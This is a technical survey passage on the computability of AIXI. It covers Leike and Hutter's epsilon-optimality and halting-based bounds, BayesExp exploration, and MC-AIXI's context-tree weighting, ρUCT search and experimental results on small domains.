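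Wyeth and Hutter also prove that, on the ignorance reading, the value function is lower semicomputable, and not merely limit computable, if the environment is lower semicomputable and the agent's utility is both lower semicomputable and continuous. Continuity means that distant events change the utility of a history very little. On the other reading, the value can fail to be lower semicomputable when rewards may be negative. For example, if we flip the sign of every reward in a set of positive rewards and 0, a program can approach the value only from above.

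The gain holds for the value at the start, before any history, but conditioning on a history often destroys it. It does not directly improve the result for epsilon-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit computability, and it does not remove the problem of ties. Whether one number is strictly larger than another is still a $\Sigma^0_2$ question when a program can approach both only from below.

Their paper also extends the name AIXI to agents that maximise any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity is needed to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose an agent without discounting is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and the reward for doing so in cycle $t$ is $1-1/t$. Waiting one more cycle always gives a higher reward, but never pressing gives nothing, so no policy is optimal.

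Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of ending. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and that a well-founded normalisation might be better than either reading. For an agent whose lowest reward is above 0, the choice of reading changes which of two simple policies is better, so a theorem proved under one reading need not hold under the other.

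## Checking whether any program can come close to it

When two actions are tied, a program may never settle on the one AIXI chooses, but both are equally good. Leike and Hutter therefore require only an ε-optimal policy. They prove that such a policy exists at the same level of the arithmetical hierarchy as the optimal value function, one level below their bound for exactly optimal policies. AIXI's optimal value is limit computable, so for every ε above zero some program converges to an ε-optimal version of AIXI with an infinite horizon. Leike and Hutter called this the main result of their 2015 paper on AIXI.

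### Settling on a good enough action

Their construction estimates the value of each action to within ε/2, rounds the estimates to a grid, and takes the action with the highest result, breaking ties by a fixed order. A program without an oracle cannot tell when its estimates have become that accurate, so it has to work by trial and error. It can keep a current recommendation and switch only when another action's estimate is higher by more than a margin δ. The estimates converge, so eventually each is within δ/4 of the true value. From then on, the program switches only to actions whose true value is higher by more than δ/2, which can happen only finitely often because values lie between 0 and 1. The final recommendation is worth at most δ less than the best action. If two actions have equal value, their estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, but eventually never by more than δ.

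This bounds the loss from one action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, but it does not bound the loss from choosing a slightly suboptimal action in every cycle. Suppose each cycle counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and in every cycle one action gives reward 1 and the other gives 0. Taking the bad action once lowers the value by only 0.01, so a program with a margin of 0.05 may recommend it. Since the program faces the same comparison in every cycle, it may take the bad action forever and get a value of 0, when the best attainable value is 1.

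Leike and Hutter's published construction uses the same accuracy at every history, so it has this gap. The theorem still holds if the margin shrinks to $\varepsilon/2^{t+1}$ in cycle $t$, because the losses from all cycles then add up to at most $\varepsilon/2$ and the program still settles at every history. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the margin is 0.0125 in the first cycle and 0.00625 in the second, so in the example the program takes the bad action at most once.

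An ε-optimal AIMU, by contrast, is computable, because the program can ignore distant rewards. For a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it has to look 299 cycles ahead, after which only ε/2 of the discount weight remains. Then it stops and outputs an action with a proven bound on the loss. (Computable does not mean feasible: with two actions and four percepts, 299 cycles give about $10^{270}$ branches.)

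*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls a function estimable if a program can compute it to any precision chosen in advance. AIMU's value is estimable, but Leike and Hutter prove only that AIXI's value is limit computable, which amounts to approximating it with what the 2025 paper calls "arbitrary but unknown precision".

### A recommendation that flips

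Recall the three programs from the first example. P has 3 bits and rewards going left, Q has 5 bits and rewards going right, and R has 2 bits and has printed nothing so far. Suppose that R simulates a certain Turing machine with five states and, if that machine halts, prints a percept that rewards going right. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989. It halts after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state machine runs longer and still halts. With a horizon of one cycle, an anytime program for AIXI gives these answers:

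| Steps of R simulated | Estimated value of left | Estimated value of right | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | left |
| 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | left |
| 47,176,869 | 0.80 | 0.20 | left |
| 47,176,870 or more | 0.31 | 0.69 | right |

A computer that simulates a billion steps per second reaches the last row in a twentieth of a second. But at least one six-state machine halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen tens, $10^{10^{\cdot^{\cdot^{\cdot}}}}$, and if R simulates that machine instead, no physical computer will reach the last row. Right is still the correct answer, and a program that goes left falls more than 0.38 short of the best value. Every row before the last would be the same if R never halted, but then left would be correct.

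We cannot compute how long to wait. The longest running time among halting programs of $n$ bits grows faster than any computable function of $n$. If a computable function bounded it, we could decide whether a program halts by running it for that many steps.

More computation can also make the answer worse for a while. If a fourth program, also of 2 bits, eventually prints a percept that rewards going left, the totals become 12/32 for left and 9/32 for right. The recommendation goes from left to right and back to left, so it was correct at the start and wrong in the middle. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, makes this point about Solomonoff's predictor. An approximation from below never gets worse, but limit computability does not guarantee this. The supply of late programs also never runs out. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal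 Induction*, expect any realistic attempt at universal prediction to encounter an endless sequence of candidate programs.

In some cases a program can prove its answer is final. If R had 7 bits, its weight would be 1/128, and left's lead of 3/32 over right would hold whatever R printed. A program could add up the weights of all hypotheses it has not yet decided, and stop once the leading action's lead exceeds that sum. But this helps only for very short histories. After percepts to which the mixture gives a probability of $2^{-40}$, the lead is at most $2^{-40}$, and a single undecided program shorter than 40 bits outweighs it. The agent would have to find out for every such program whether it ever prints matching percepts. A five-state machine takes about 44 bits to write down, and mathematicians needed 35 years after Marxen and Buntrock's discovery to settle which of those machines halt.

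### One ninth short of AIXI

Leike and Hutter show that, for one universal machine, a program that avoids simulating R still cannot come within ε = 1/9 of AIXI.

They start with any universal mixture ξ and build an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ until the agent has observed $n-1$ ones followed by a zero. The next action then concerns program number $n$. Action α gives reward 1/2 forever. Action β gives reward 1 forever if program $n$ halts, and otherwise no further percept comes. The new mixture is

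$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac18\,\xi.$$

It still gives positive weight to every environment in ξ, so it is universal too.

When the agent reaches the choice, ν and ξ have given its history the same probability, so their relative weights are unchanged. If program $n$ halts, ν contributes $\tfrac12\times(1-\tfrac12)=\tfrac14$ to β's lead. The rest of the mixture can reduce that lead by at most 1/8, so β leads by at least 1/8. If program $n$ never halts, α is worth 1/2 in ν and β is worth 0, so α leads by at least 1/8. (Rescaling the weights to 4/5 and 1/5, so that they add up to 1, makes the lead at least 1/5.) Taking the worse action therefore lowers the value by more than 1/9, and every 1/9-optimal policy takes β exactly when program $n$ halts.

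No program that always outputs an action and stops can do this for every $n$. On this machine, every such program falls at least 1/9 short of AIXI's value at infinitely many histories, since a lookup table could correct any finite number of errors. A program that is allowed to change its answer can do it by recommending α, running program $n$, and switching to β if program $n$ halts.

The result depends on a machine built to put half of the weight in ξ' on ν, an environment that poses halting questions. On a machine where ν takes 300 bits to write down, ν contributes a difference of only about $2^{-301}$ between the two actions, so the other hypotheses determine which is better.

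A universal machine on which a trivial program does well is just as easy to build. One such machine puts 0.99 of the weight on an environment that behaves like ξ while the agent keeps taking α, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent takes any other action. It puts the other 0.01 on ξ itself. At any history that consists only of α actions, departing from α is worth at most 0.01, so the program that always takes α is within 0.01 of AIXI at every history it can bring about. How close a program can come to AIXI therefore depends heavily on the choice of universal machine.

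The second limitation is that epsilon-optimality covers every history, including those that will never occur when the program runs. If the first observation in ν is 0, only the halting question about program number 1 matters, and a program can store the answer. We can't know that the shortfall of 1/9 affects a particular program in use unless we know that its environment can lead it to one of the histories where it errs.

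A weaker negative result holds on every universal machine. No program that takes ε as an input and always returns an action can keep its shortfall within ε for every ε > 0. The earlier proof that exact AIXI is not computable fails for a fixed ε because its hostile environment, which rewards the agent only for deviating from the program's policy, may weigh less than ε. But suppose the program takes ε as an input, and the program and the environment's code take 1,000 bits together. Set $\varepsilon=2^{-2000}$. Specifying the number 2,000 takes about 22 more bits, so the environment weighs about $2^{-1022}$, far more than ε. By the earlier argument, the program's shortfall at some history exceeds that weight or comes arbitrarily close to it, so the shortfall is greater than ε.

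So no program can take an arbitrary ε as input and produce an ε-optimal approximation of AIXI. However, the proof establishes only an extremely small shortfall from optimality, so it doesn't settle whether some program is 0.1-optimal on a natural machine.

### BayesExp

Being close to AIXI is of limited use if AIXI itself does badly in the true environment, which can happen because it explores too little. For example, a Bayesian agent of the same kind might have only two hypotheses. Going left gives reward 0.5 under both. Going right always gives 1 under hypothesis A, which has weight 0.1, and always gives 0 under hypothesis B, which has weight 0.9. If each cycle counts half as much as the one before, going left forever is worth 0.5, while going right once and then choosing the better action is worth $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.25=0.325$. The agent therefore goes left, learns nothing about which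 hypothesis is true, and keeps going left forever. If A is true, it gets half the reward it could have had in every cycle.

Leike and Hutter's last result concerns an agent that does well in the true environment μ itself. Its standard is weak asymptotic optimality, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2011. A policy π meets it if, for every environment μ in the class, with probability 1,

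$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(V^{*}_{\mu}(h_k)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_k)\bigr)\to 0,$$

where $h_k$ is the history before cycle $k$. The average shortfall has to vanish, but individual shortfalls need not. A policy that falls short by 1 in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on meets the standard, because after a million cycles it has had a thousand bad ones and its average shortfall is 0.001.

For any ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, has a shortfall that eventually stays below ε in every environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* attributes the proof to Lattimore and Hutter.

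Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from his 2013 thesis, adds deliberate exploration to AIXI. In each cycle it calculates how many bits it could expect to learn, within a limited horizon, about which hypothesis is true. If this number exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, which falls towards zero over time, it spends the whole horizon following the policy from which it expects to learn most. Otherwise it takes AIXI's action for one cycle.

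In the example, going right once would reveal whether A or B is true, which is worth 0.47 bits. If the threshold is $1/\sqrt t$, it first falls below 0.47 in cycle 5. BayesExp then goes right, learns that A is true, and continues to go right permanently after a two-cycle exploration phase.

The average shortfall vanishes because exploration becomes rare. The agent can learn only a finite amount about which hypothesis is true, say $K$ bits. Each exploration phase yields at least $\varepsilon_t$ bits on average, so there are at most about $K/\varepsilon_t$ phases up to cycle $t$. If the horizon is $H_t$ cycles long, the agent spends at most a fraction of about $K H_t/(t\,\varepsilon_t)$ of those cycles exploring. Leike and Hutter therefore require $H_t/(t\,\varepsilon_t)$ to go to zero. With the numbers above and $t$ = 1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001 and the horizon is 10 cycles, so the ratio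 is 0.01.

For some discounts, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. This happens, for example, when the reward in cycle $t$ has weight $1/t^2$. An agent in cycle 1,000 then has to look about 9,000 cycles ahead to cover 90 per cent of the remaining weight, and this horizon keeps growing in proportion to the agent's age.

BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies, so it has the same problem with ties. Leike and Hutter do not know whether it is limit computable and expect that it isn't. They replace AIXI's policy with one that is $2^{-t}$-optimal in cycle $t$, and the exploring policy with one that is $\varepsilon_t/2$-optimal. The resulting agent is limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The exploring policy needs a finite horizon here because the measure of information can fall as the horizon gets longer. Expected reward never does, so a program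 can approach its value through steady increases, but it can't rely on them for information.

### Open lower bounds

Leike and Hutter leave a gap between what they prove impossible and what they prove possible for most of these agents.

| Open question | What an answer would settle |
|---|---|
| Is ε-optimal AIXI hard to compute on every universal machine, for some fixed ε? | whether a program that stops can ever come within a modest ε of AIXI at all histories |
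| Is exact AIXI, with the recursive value, limit computable? | whether any program converges to AIXI itself |
| On some machine, does iterative AIXI meet ties infinitely often, or only finitely often? | the exact level of the older agent |
| Are the measure mixtures beyond limit computability on every machine? | whether some machine makes them usable |

No later work appears to have settled any of these questions. The sharper bound on the value function in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* does not directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI. Sterkenburg rules out the alternative of looking for the best predictor among all limit computable ones. The best one would have to lie outside that class, for the same reason that no computable predictor is universal, and the same problem recurs at every higher level.

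### When the program has to act

All of these positive results concern the answer a program eventually settles on at each history, but a program in use has to act before then. If a computable rule determines when it stops calculating, the program and the rule together form a computable policy, and the theorems about settled answers no longer apply. Sterkenburg describes the same dilemma for prediction, where a computable stopping rule destroys universal reliability and an incomputable one is useless.

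So in a value guarantee, ε bounds the loss of the program's final recommendation, but no general bound covers its current one. In the example with R, the program's loss was 0.38 until R halted, no matter how small we made ε. Sometimes a program can prove that the undecided hypotheses no longer matter, and then the bound holds for the action it is about to take.

The limit guarantee for the modified BayesExp involves two infinite processes, since the number of cycles goes to infinity and the program has to finish converging within each cycle. If we cut off the calculation by a computable, deterministic rule, the resulting policy is computable, so some computable environment rewards only deviations from it. In that environment, the average shortfall stays at 1 however many cycles pass. The program may do well in a smaller class of environments, but that needs its own proof. Showing that the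 program approximates AIXI is not enough, because Sterkenburg shows that this description is very easy to satisfy. He notes that for any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine and finite bounds under which the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal.

A behaviour guarantee carries over to a running program at a given history only if two conditions hold. AIXI's action must beat the alternatives by more than ε, so that every ε-optimal policy takes it, and the program must have settled on its final answer. We can check the first condition if we know the values, but we usually can't tell from the program's output whether the second holds. If we have proved that AIXI moves right at a particular history, we can instead write that into the program as a fixed rule, and the program will move right there from its first second of running.

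## Monte Carlo AIXI with context-tree weighting

Veness and colleagues avoided the problem of silent programs like R by giving MC-AIXI hypotheses that each return a probability for the next percept after a fixed number of steps. Context tree weighting averages over all of these hypotheses exactly, and a sampling search called ρUCT does the planning. With more computing time, the sampling error shrinks toward zero, but MC-AIXI's hypotheses still differ from AIXI's.

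### Trees in place of programs

MC-AIXI writes actions, observations and rewards as bits and predicts each percept one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, in which the probability of the next bit depends only on the most recent bits. The program starts at the root of the tree, takes the branch for the last bit, then the branch for the bit before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. In an example from Veness and colleagues, the tree stops after one step if the last bit is 1 but looks one bit further back if the last bit is 0. After 1110, the last bit is 0 and the one before it is 1, which leads to a leaf that gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1.

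The program has to learn both the probabilities in the leaves and the shape of the tree. For the probabilities it uses the KT estimator, which Krichevsky and Trofimov published in 1981. If a leaf has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

The estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 3/4 after a single 1, and reaches 0.95 after nine ones in a row. It never reaches 0 or 1, so both bit values always have positive probability. The same formula results from a Bayesian average over every possible probability between 0 and 1, with extra prior weight near the two ends.

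For the tree's shape, the program starts with a prior over all trees of depth at most $D$. Veness and colleagues define this prior through a code for trees. The code goes through the tree from the root, with a 1 for every node that branches and a 0 for every leaf, but it omits leaves at depth $D$ because they cannot branch. If the code for a tree $M$ has length $\Gamma_D(M)$, the prior weight of $M$ is $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$. With $D=3$, the tree in the last example has the code 10100 and the weight 1/32. The weights of all trees of depth at most $D$ add up to 1.

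This prior favours small trees in the way that AIXI's favours short programs, but a rule with a short program can need a large tree. One example is the rule that the next bit is 1 if an odd number of the last ten bits were 1. A short program can compute this rule, but a tree needs all 1,024 leaves at depth 10 to represent it. With $D=10$ that tree has weight $2^{-1023}$, and the agent has to learn the probability in each leaf separately.

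### Context tree weighting on four bits

With $D=1$ there are two trees. One is a single leaf, which ignores the past, and the other has two leaves, one for each value of the previous bit. Each tree has a one-bit code, so each starts with weight 1/2. Suppose the data are 0101 and the bit before them was 1.

| Next bit | Previous bit | Probability from one leaf | Probability from two leaves | Weight of the two-leaf tree afterwards |
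|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 6/7 |

The one-leaf tree gives the string probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38=3/128$. In the two-leaf tree, the leaf for "previous bit 1" has recorded two zeros and the leaf for "previous bit 0" has recorded two ones. Each leaf gives its bits probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34=3/8$, so the tree gives the string probability 9/64. The mixture probability is the average of the two trees' probabilities, 21/256, and the two-leaf tree ends with 6/7 of the weight. The mixture then predicts 0 as the next bit with probability $\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac67\cdot\tfrac56=11/14$, about 0.79.

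For larger $D$, a list of all trees is out of the question. There are 2 trees for $D=1$, then 5, 26 and 677, and for $D=96$, the depth in most of the experiments, there are more than $2^{2^{95}}$. Context tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, avoids the list. It keeps one full tree of depth $D$ and stores at every node $n$ the KT probability of the bits that passed through that node, $\mathrm{KT}(n)$. It then computes a weighted probability from the bottom up:

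$$P_w(n)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{KT}(n) & \text{if } n \text{ has depth } D,\\[2pt] \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the two nodes below $n$. The first term covers all trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers all trees that branch there. The product is correct because each bit passes through only one of the two branches. In the example the root gets $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{3}{128}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac38=21/256$, the same number as before.

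At the root, $P_w$ equals the prior-weighted average over all trees of depth at most $D$. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root, which is 97 nodes for $D=96$. The program therefore does exact Bayesian averaging over a very large class of trees, and its work per bit does not grow with the length of the history.

### Actions and whole percepts

The agent chooses its own actions, so it does not need to predict them. Veness and colleagues therefore add the bits of each action to the context without updating any estimate. The program then predicts the percept one bit at a time, adding each bit to the context for the next.

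A single tree has a drawback here. The same recent bits can come before the first bit of an observation and before the last bit of a reward, and the tree then pools two unrelated statistics in one leaf. The factored version, which the experiments use, keeps a separate tree for each position in the percept. The tree for position $i$ has depth $D+i-1$, so that every bit of a percept can depend on the same stretch of earlier history. If a percept has $k$ bits, the probability of all percepts so far is a product of $k$ mixtures:

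$$\Upsilon(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\;\sum_{M_i}2^{-\Gamma(M_i)}\,\Pr\nolimits_{M_i}\bigl(i\text{-th bits of } e_1,\dots,e_t\bigr).$$

The depth is measured in bits, so it can cover only a few cycles. In the Kuhn poker experiment, a cycle takes 8 bits, so a depth of 42 reaches back about five cycles. In the Pac-Man experiment, a cycle takes 26 bits, so a depth of 96 reaches back fewer than four.

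In Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI, this changes only the last sum, which now runs over trees instead of programs. The change removes every source of uncomputability described in the previous sections. The probabilities in $\Upsilon$ add up to 1, so the recursive and iterative values are the same. They are all fractions that a program can calculate exactly, so for a finite horizon it can also recognise a tie. The agent that plans with $\Upsilon$ by full expectimax, called the exact tree agent here, is computable, and MC-AIXI's search approaches it when given more time. Nothing in the construction brings MC-AIXI closer to AIXI, which is a different agent, as the search gets longer.

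### The search

In Pac-Man, with 4 actions, $2^{16}$ possible observations and a horizon of 4 cycles, full expectimax would have to search $2^{72}$ branches, or about $5\times10^{21}$, even without counting the rewards. Veness and colleagues' ρUCT samples possible futures instead of searching them all. It generalises UCT, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári's 2006 search algorithm, which had proved successful in computer Go.

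The search builds a tree of possible futures from the current history. Decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, alternate with chance nodes, where the model picks a percept, just as maxima alternate with sums in expectimax. Every node stores how often the search has visited it and the average reward that followed. Each simulation has four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program picks an action at each decision node by the exploration rule below, and draws a percept from $\Upsilon$ at each chance node, until it leaves the part of the tree that it has already built.
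2. **Expansion.** It adds one new node there.
3. **Simulation.** From the new node to the horizon it takes random actions and draws percepts from the model.
4. **Backpropagation.** It adds the total reward to the averages of all the nodes it passed through.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. The exploration rule picks the action $a$ with the largest

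$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward after taking $a$ at history $h$, $m$ is the number of cycles left, rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $T$ counts visits, and $C$ is a constant. The program first tries every action once. Suppose that after 100 visits to a node, left has a scaled average of 0.6 from 90 tries and right has 0.4 from 10 tries. With $C=1$ left scores $0.6+0.23=0.83$ and right scores $0.4+0.68=1.08$, so the next simulation goes right. The second term shrinks as an action gets more tries and grows slowly while the search neglects it.

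Within a simulation, the program updates the context trees with every percept it draws, as if the percept had really occurred, and reverses the updates afterwards. Later steps in the simulation therefore use what the agent would have learned by then. This is why going left was worth 1.8 instead of 1.6 in the example with programs P and Q. In principle, the agent will explore for the right reasons, since an action that reveals something useful leads to higher simulated rewards.

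The agent's planning counts the benefit of information only if that benefit arrives within the horizon, which is 2 to 12 cycles in the experiments. Veness and colleagues therefore also make the agent act at random with probability $\epsilon\gamma^t$, which falls over time.

| Part of AIXI | Replacement in MC-AIXI | Effect of more computing time |
|---|---|---|
| All lower semicomputable environments | Trees over the last $D$ bits or slightly more | Allows a larger $D$, but the memory stays finite |
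| Weight from the shortest program | Weight from the size of the tree | None |
| Full expectimax | Sampling with ρUCT | Closes the gap in the limit |
| Horizon up to the end of the agent's life | Fixed horizon of a few cycles | Allows a longer horizon |
| Exploration through planning alone | Random actions as well | Makes them less necessary as the horizon grows |

### Guarantees for the predictions

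The bound of $K(\mu)\ln 2$ on AIXI's total prediction error is a special case of Veness and colleagues' first theorem, which holds for any Bayesian mixture $\xi$ over any class $\mathcal M$. For every true environment $\mu$, every $n$ and every sequence of actions, the total expected squared error over the first $n$ cycles is at most

$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal M}\bigl\{-\ln w(\rho)+D_n(\mu,\rho)\bigr\}.$$

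Here $D_n(\mu,\rho)$ is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $\mu$ and the hypothesis $\rho$ give to the first $n$ percepts. The theorem bounds the error relative to the best hypothesis in the class, even if $\mu$ is not in the class. But for environments outside the tree class, $D_n$ can grow in proportion to $n$ even for the best hypothesis, and then the bound does not guarantee that the predictions improve.

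If the environment is a set of trees with fixed probabilities, $D_n$ comes only from learning those probabilities. A tree with $L$ leaves contributes at most $L\,\gamma(n/L)$, where $\gamma(z)=\tfrac12\log z+1$ for $z\ge1$ and $\gamma(z)=z$ for $z<1$. (This $\gamma$ is not the discount.) Suppose the percept is a single reward bit that depends only on the agent's latest action, which is also one bit. Then two leaves are enough. Over 10,000 cycles, learning contributes at most 14.3, the prior with $D=1$ adds 0.7, and the average squared error is at most 0.0015 per cycle.

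If the tree needs a million leaves, the bound for the same 10,000 cycles is about 1 per cycle or more. That is nearly useless, because the squared error between two distributions cannot exceed 2. The bound becomes useful only once the agent has seen many more cycles than the tree has leaves.

*Context Tree Switching* (2011) gives the matching result for plain sequences as a code length, with the same two terms plus 2 bits for the coding itself. Without the coding term, the bound is nearly tight for the string 0101. The rule "always switch" gives this string probability 1 and the mixture gives it 21/256, a loss of 3.6 bits. The bound is 4 bits, with 1 for the tree and 3 for the two leaves.

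The second theorem concerns value. If the environment consists of such trees, then for any fixed policy $\pi$ the squared difference between the policy's value in $\Upsilon$ and its value in the true environment, added up over a lifetime of $b$ cycles, is at most

$$2H^3r_{\max}^2\Bigl[\sum_i\Gamma(M_i)+\sum_i L_i\,\gamma(b/L_i)\Bigr],$$

where $H$ is the planning horizon, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward and $L_i$ the number of leaves of tree $i$. The bracket grows only logarithmically with $b$, so the average error goes to zero. The factor $H^3$ makes this slow. In the two-leaf example with a horizon of 10, the bound after 10,000 cycles allows a typical error of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and after a million cycles an error of 0.2. This is a limit guarantee of the same kind as the one Leike and Hutter use for AIXI, so an agent in Hutter's hell satisfies it too.

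### Guarantees for the behaviour

Only the third theorem is about how well the agent acts. It covers stationary environments whose next percept depends on the last $n$ cycles and that are ergodic, meaning that some policy can bring about every possible sequence of $n$ cycles again and again. This excludes heaven-and-hell environments, where a mistake can be permanent. In a countable class of such ergodic environments, the average reward of the agent that plans exactly to the end of its life approaches the best possible average as its life gets longer.

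Two gaps separate this theorem from the program. Veness and colleagues acknowledge one, writing that their argument "isn't completely rigorous" because the KT estimator averages over uncountably many probabilities and the theorem requires a countable class. They suggest that a fine grid of probabilities would behave in almost the same way. This is plausible, and a computer's rounded numbers already form such a grid.

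The other gap seems more serious to me because the theorem's agent plans for its whole remaining life, while the program plans a few cycles ahead.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.1, while action B gives 0 the first four times it is taken, 1 the fifth time, and then repeats this pattern. Always taking B earns an average of 0.2 per step. An agent with a horizon of 4 calculates a total reward of 0.4 for A and 0 for B, so it always takes A and earns half as much, no matter how well it knows the environment or how many simulations it runs.

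### Guarantees for the search

Veness and colleagues state that, as the number of simulations goes to infinity, ρUCT's estimated value of a history converges to the expectimax value and its probability of picking a suboptimal action goes to zero. They take this from Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis of UCT.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the main proof in that analysis is "incorrect as stated". One step requires certain random quantities to be conditionally independent, but in a search tree they are not, because choices deep in the tree depend on the results of earlier simulations. Shah and colleagues prove convergence, with a rate, for a different exploration bonus. For an action tried $s$ times at a node visited $t$ times, their bonus is proportional to $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln t/s}$. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues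 (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the result from deterministic moves to random ones with fixed probabilities. ρUCT needs this case, since $\Upsilon$ fixes the probability of every percept after every simulated history. But MC-AIXI uses the logarithmic bonus, so neither result applies to the program as published.

The bare limit also holds for the logarithmic bonus, by a simpler argument. At the last decision before the horizon, the average reward of each action converges because the percepts are independent draws. An action's bonus grows without limit while the action goes untried, so the search tries every action infinitely often. Once the averages have settled, an action that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ is tried again only while its bonus exceeds about $\Delta$, which happens about $C^2\ln T/\Delta^2$ times in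 $T$ visits. Its share of the visits therefore goes to zero, and the average at the node approaches the value of the best action. The same argument then applies one decision earlier, and so on up to the root.

This argument gives no guarantee of speed. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed that UCT can take extremely long to find the best path. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in their proofs. The bad case is a chain of decisions to stop or go on. In a chain of 16, stopping at once gives 15/16, stopping one step later gives 14/16, and so on down to 0, but going on to the end gives 1. At each step, going on looks worse than stopping, so the search rarely does it, but it must go on 16 times in a row to reach the reward of 1. UCT needs more than $e^{e^{25}}$ simulations to get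 there for the first time.

The bonus $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ has the same problem. For a chain of 25, Orseau and Munos's lower bound for it is $2^{1024}$ simulations, whereas an exhaustive search of the whole binary tree takes $2^{25}$ steps. So a proof that the search converges gives little reason to trust it after 500 simulations. But the chain is an artificial case, and only experiments can show whether the search works on ordinary problems.

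### Eight small domains

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine domains without giving it the rules. The agent first gathered experience while choosing some of its actions at random. They then switched off the random actions and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles.

In several of the domains, the agent can't observe important information. In the 1d maze, which is a row of four cells with the reward in the third, and in the 4×4 grid, it never observes its position. In the cheese maze it sees only the walls around it. In Tiger it chooses between two doors, one with gold (+10) behind it and the other with a tiger (−100). It can also listen for the tiger, which loses it 1 point and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. In Extended Tiger the gold is worth 30, but the agent starts seated, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand before opening a door. The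 other three small domains are games. They are TicTacToe against a random player, rock-paper-scissors against a player with a predictable habit, and Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against an opponent who plays a Nash equilibrium strategy.

The table lists the resources the agent used to do well in each domain. Values in the last column come from the domain's rules where the rules determine them.

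| Domain | Depth $D$ | Horizon | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward per cycle | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | – |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | about 4.8 |
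| 4×4 grid | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | – |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

In the rock-paper-scissors game, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. The scissors rounds average zero points, and the paper rounds, a quarter of the total, each win a point. The agent found a strategy that averages exactly a quarter point per round, although it involves losing on purpose.

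The Tiger score is above the optimum by luck. The best policy listens until the tiger has been reported behind one door two more times than behind the other, then opens the door with fewer reports, and earns 1.08 per cycle in the long run. Opening the wrong door scores 110 points less than opening the right one, so the excess over 5,000 cycles is less than the agent would gain by opening two fewer wrong doors than expected.

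Veness and colleagues describe all eight results as optimal or nearly so, but the agent seems to have fallen short of that in Extended Tiger. If standing up loses 1 point, as listening does, an agent can average about 4.8 points per cycle by listening until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, then standing up and opening the other door. Waiting for a lead of three averages about 3.9, close to the agent's 3.97. The horizon of 4 cycles may explain this. With a lead of two, listening once more raises the expected total over the next four cycles from 23.1 to 24.6. It lowers the long-run average by delaying every later round, but those rounds lie beyond the horizon.

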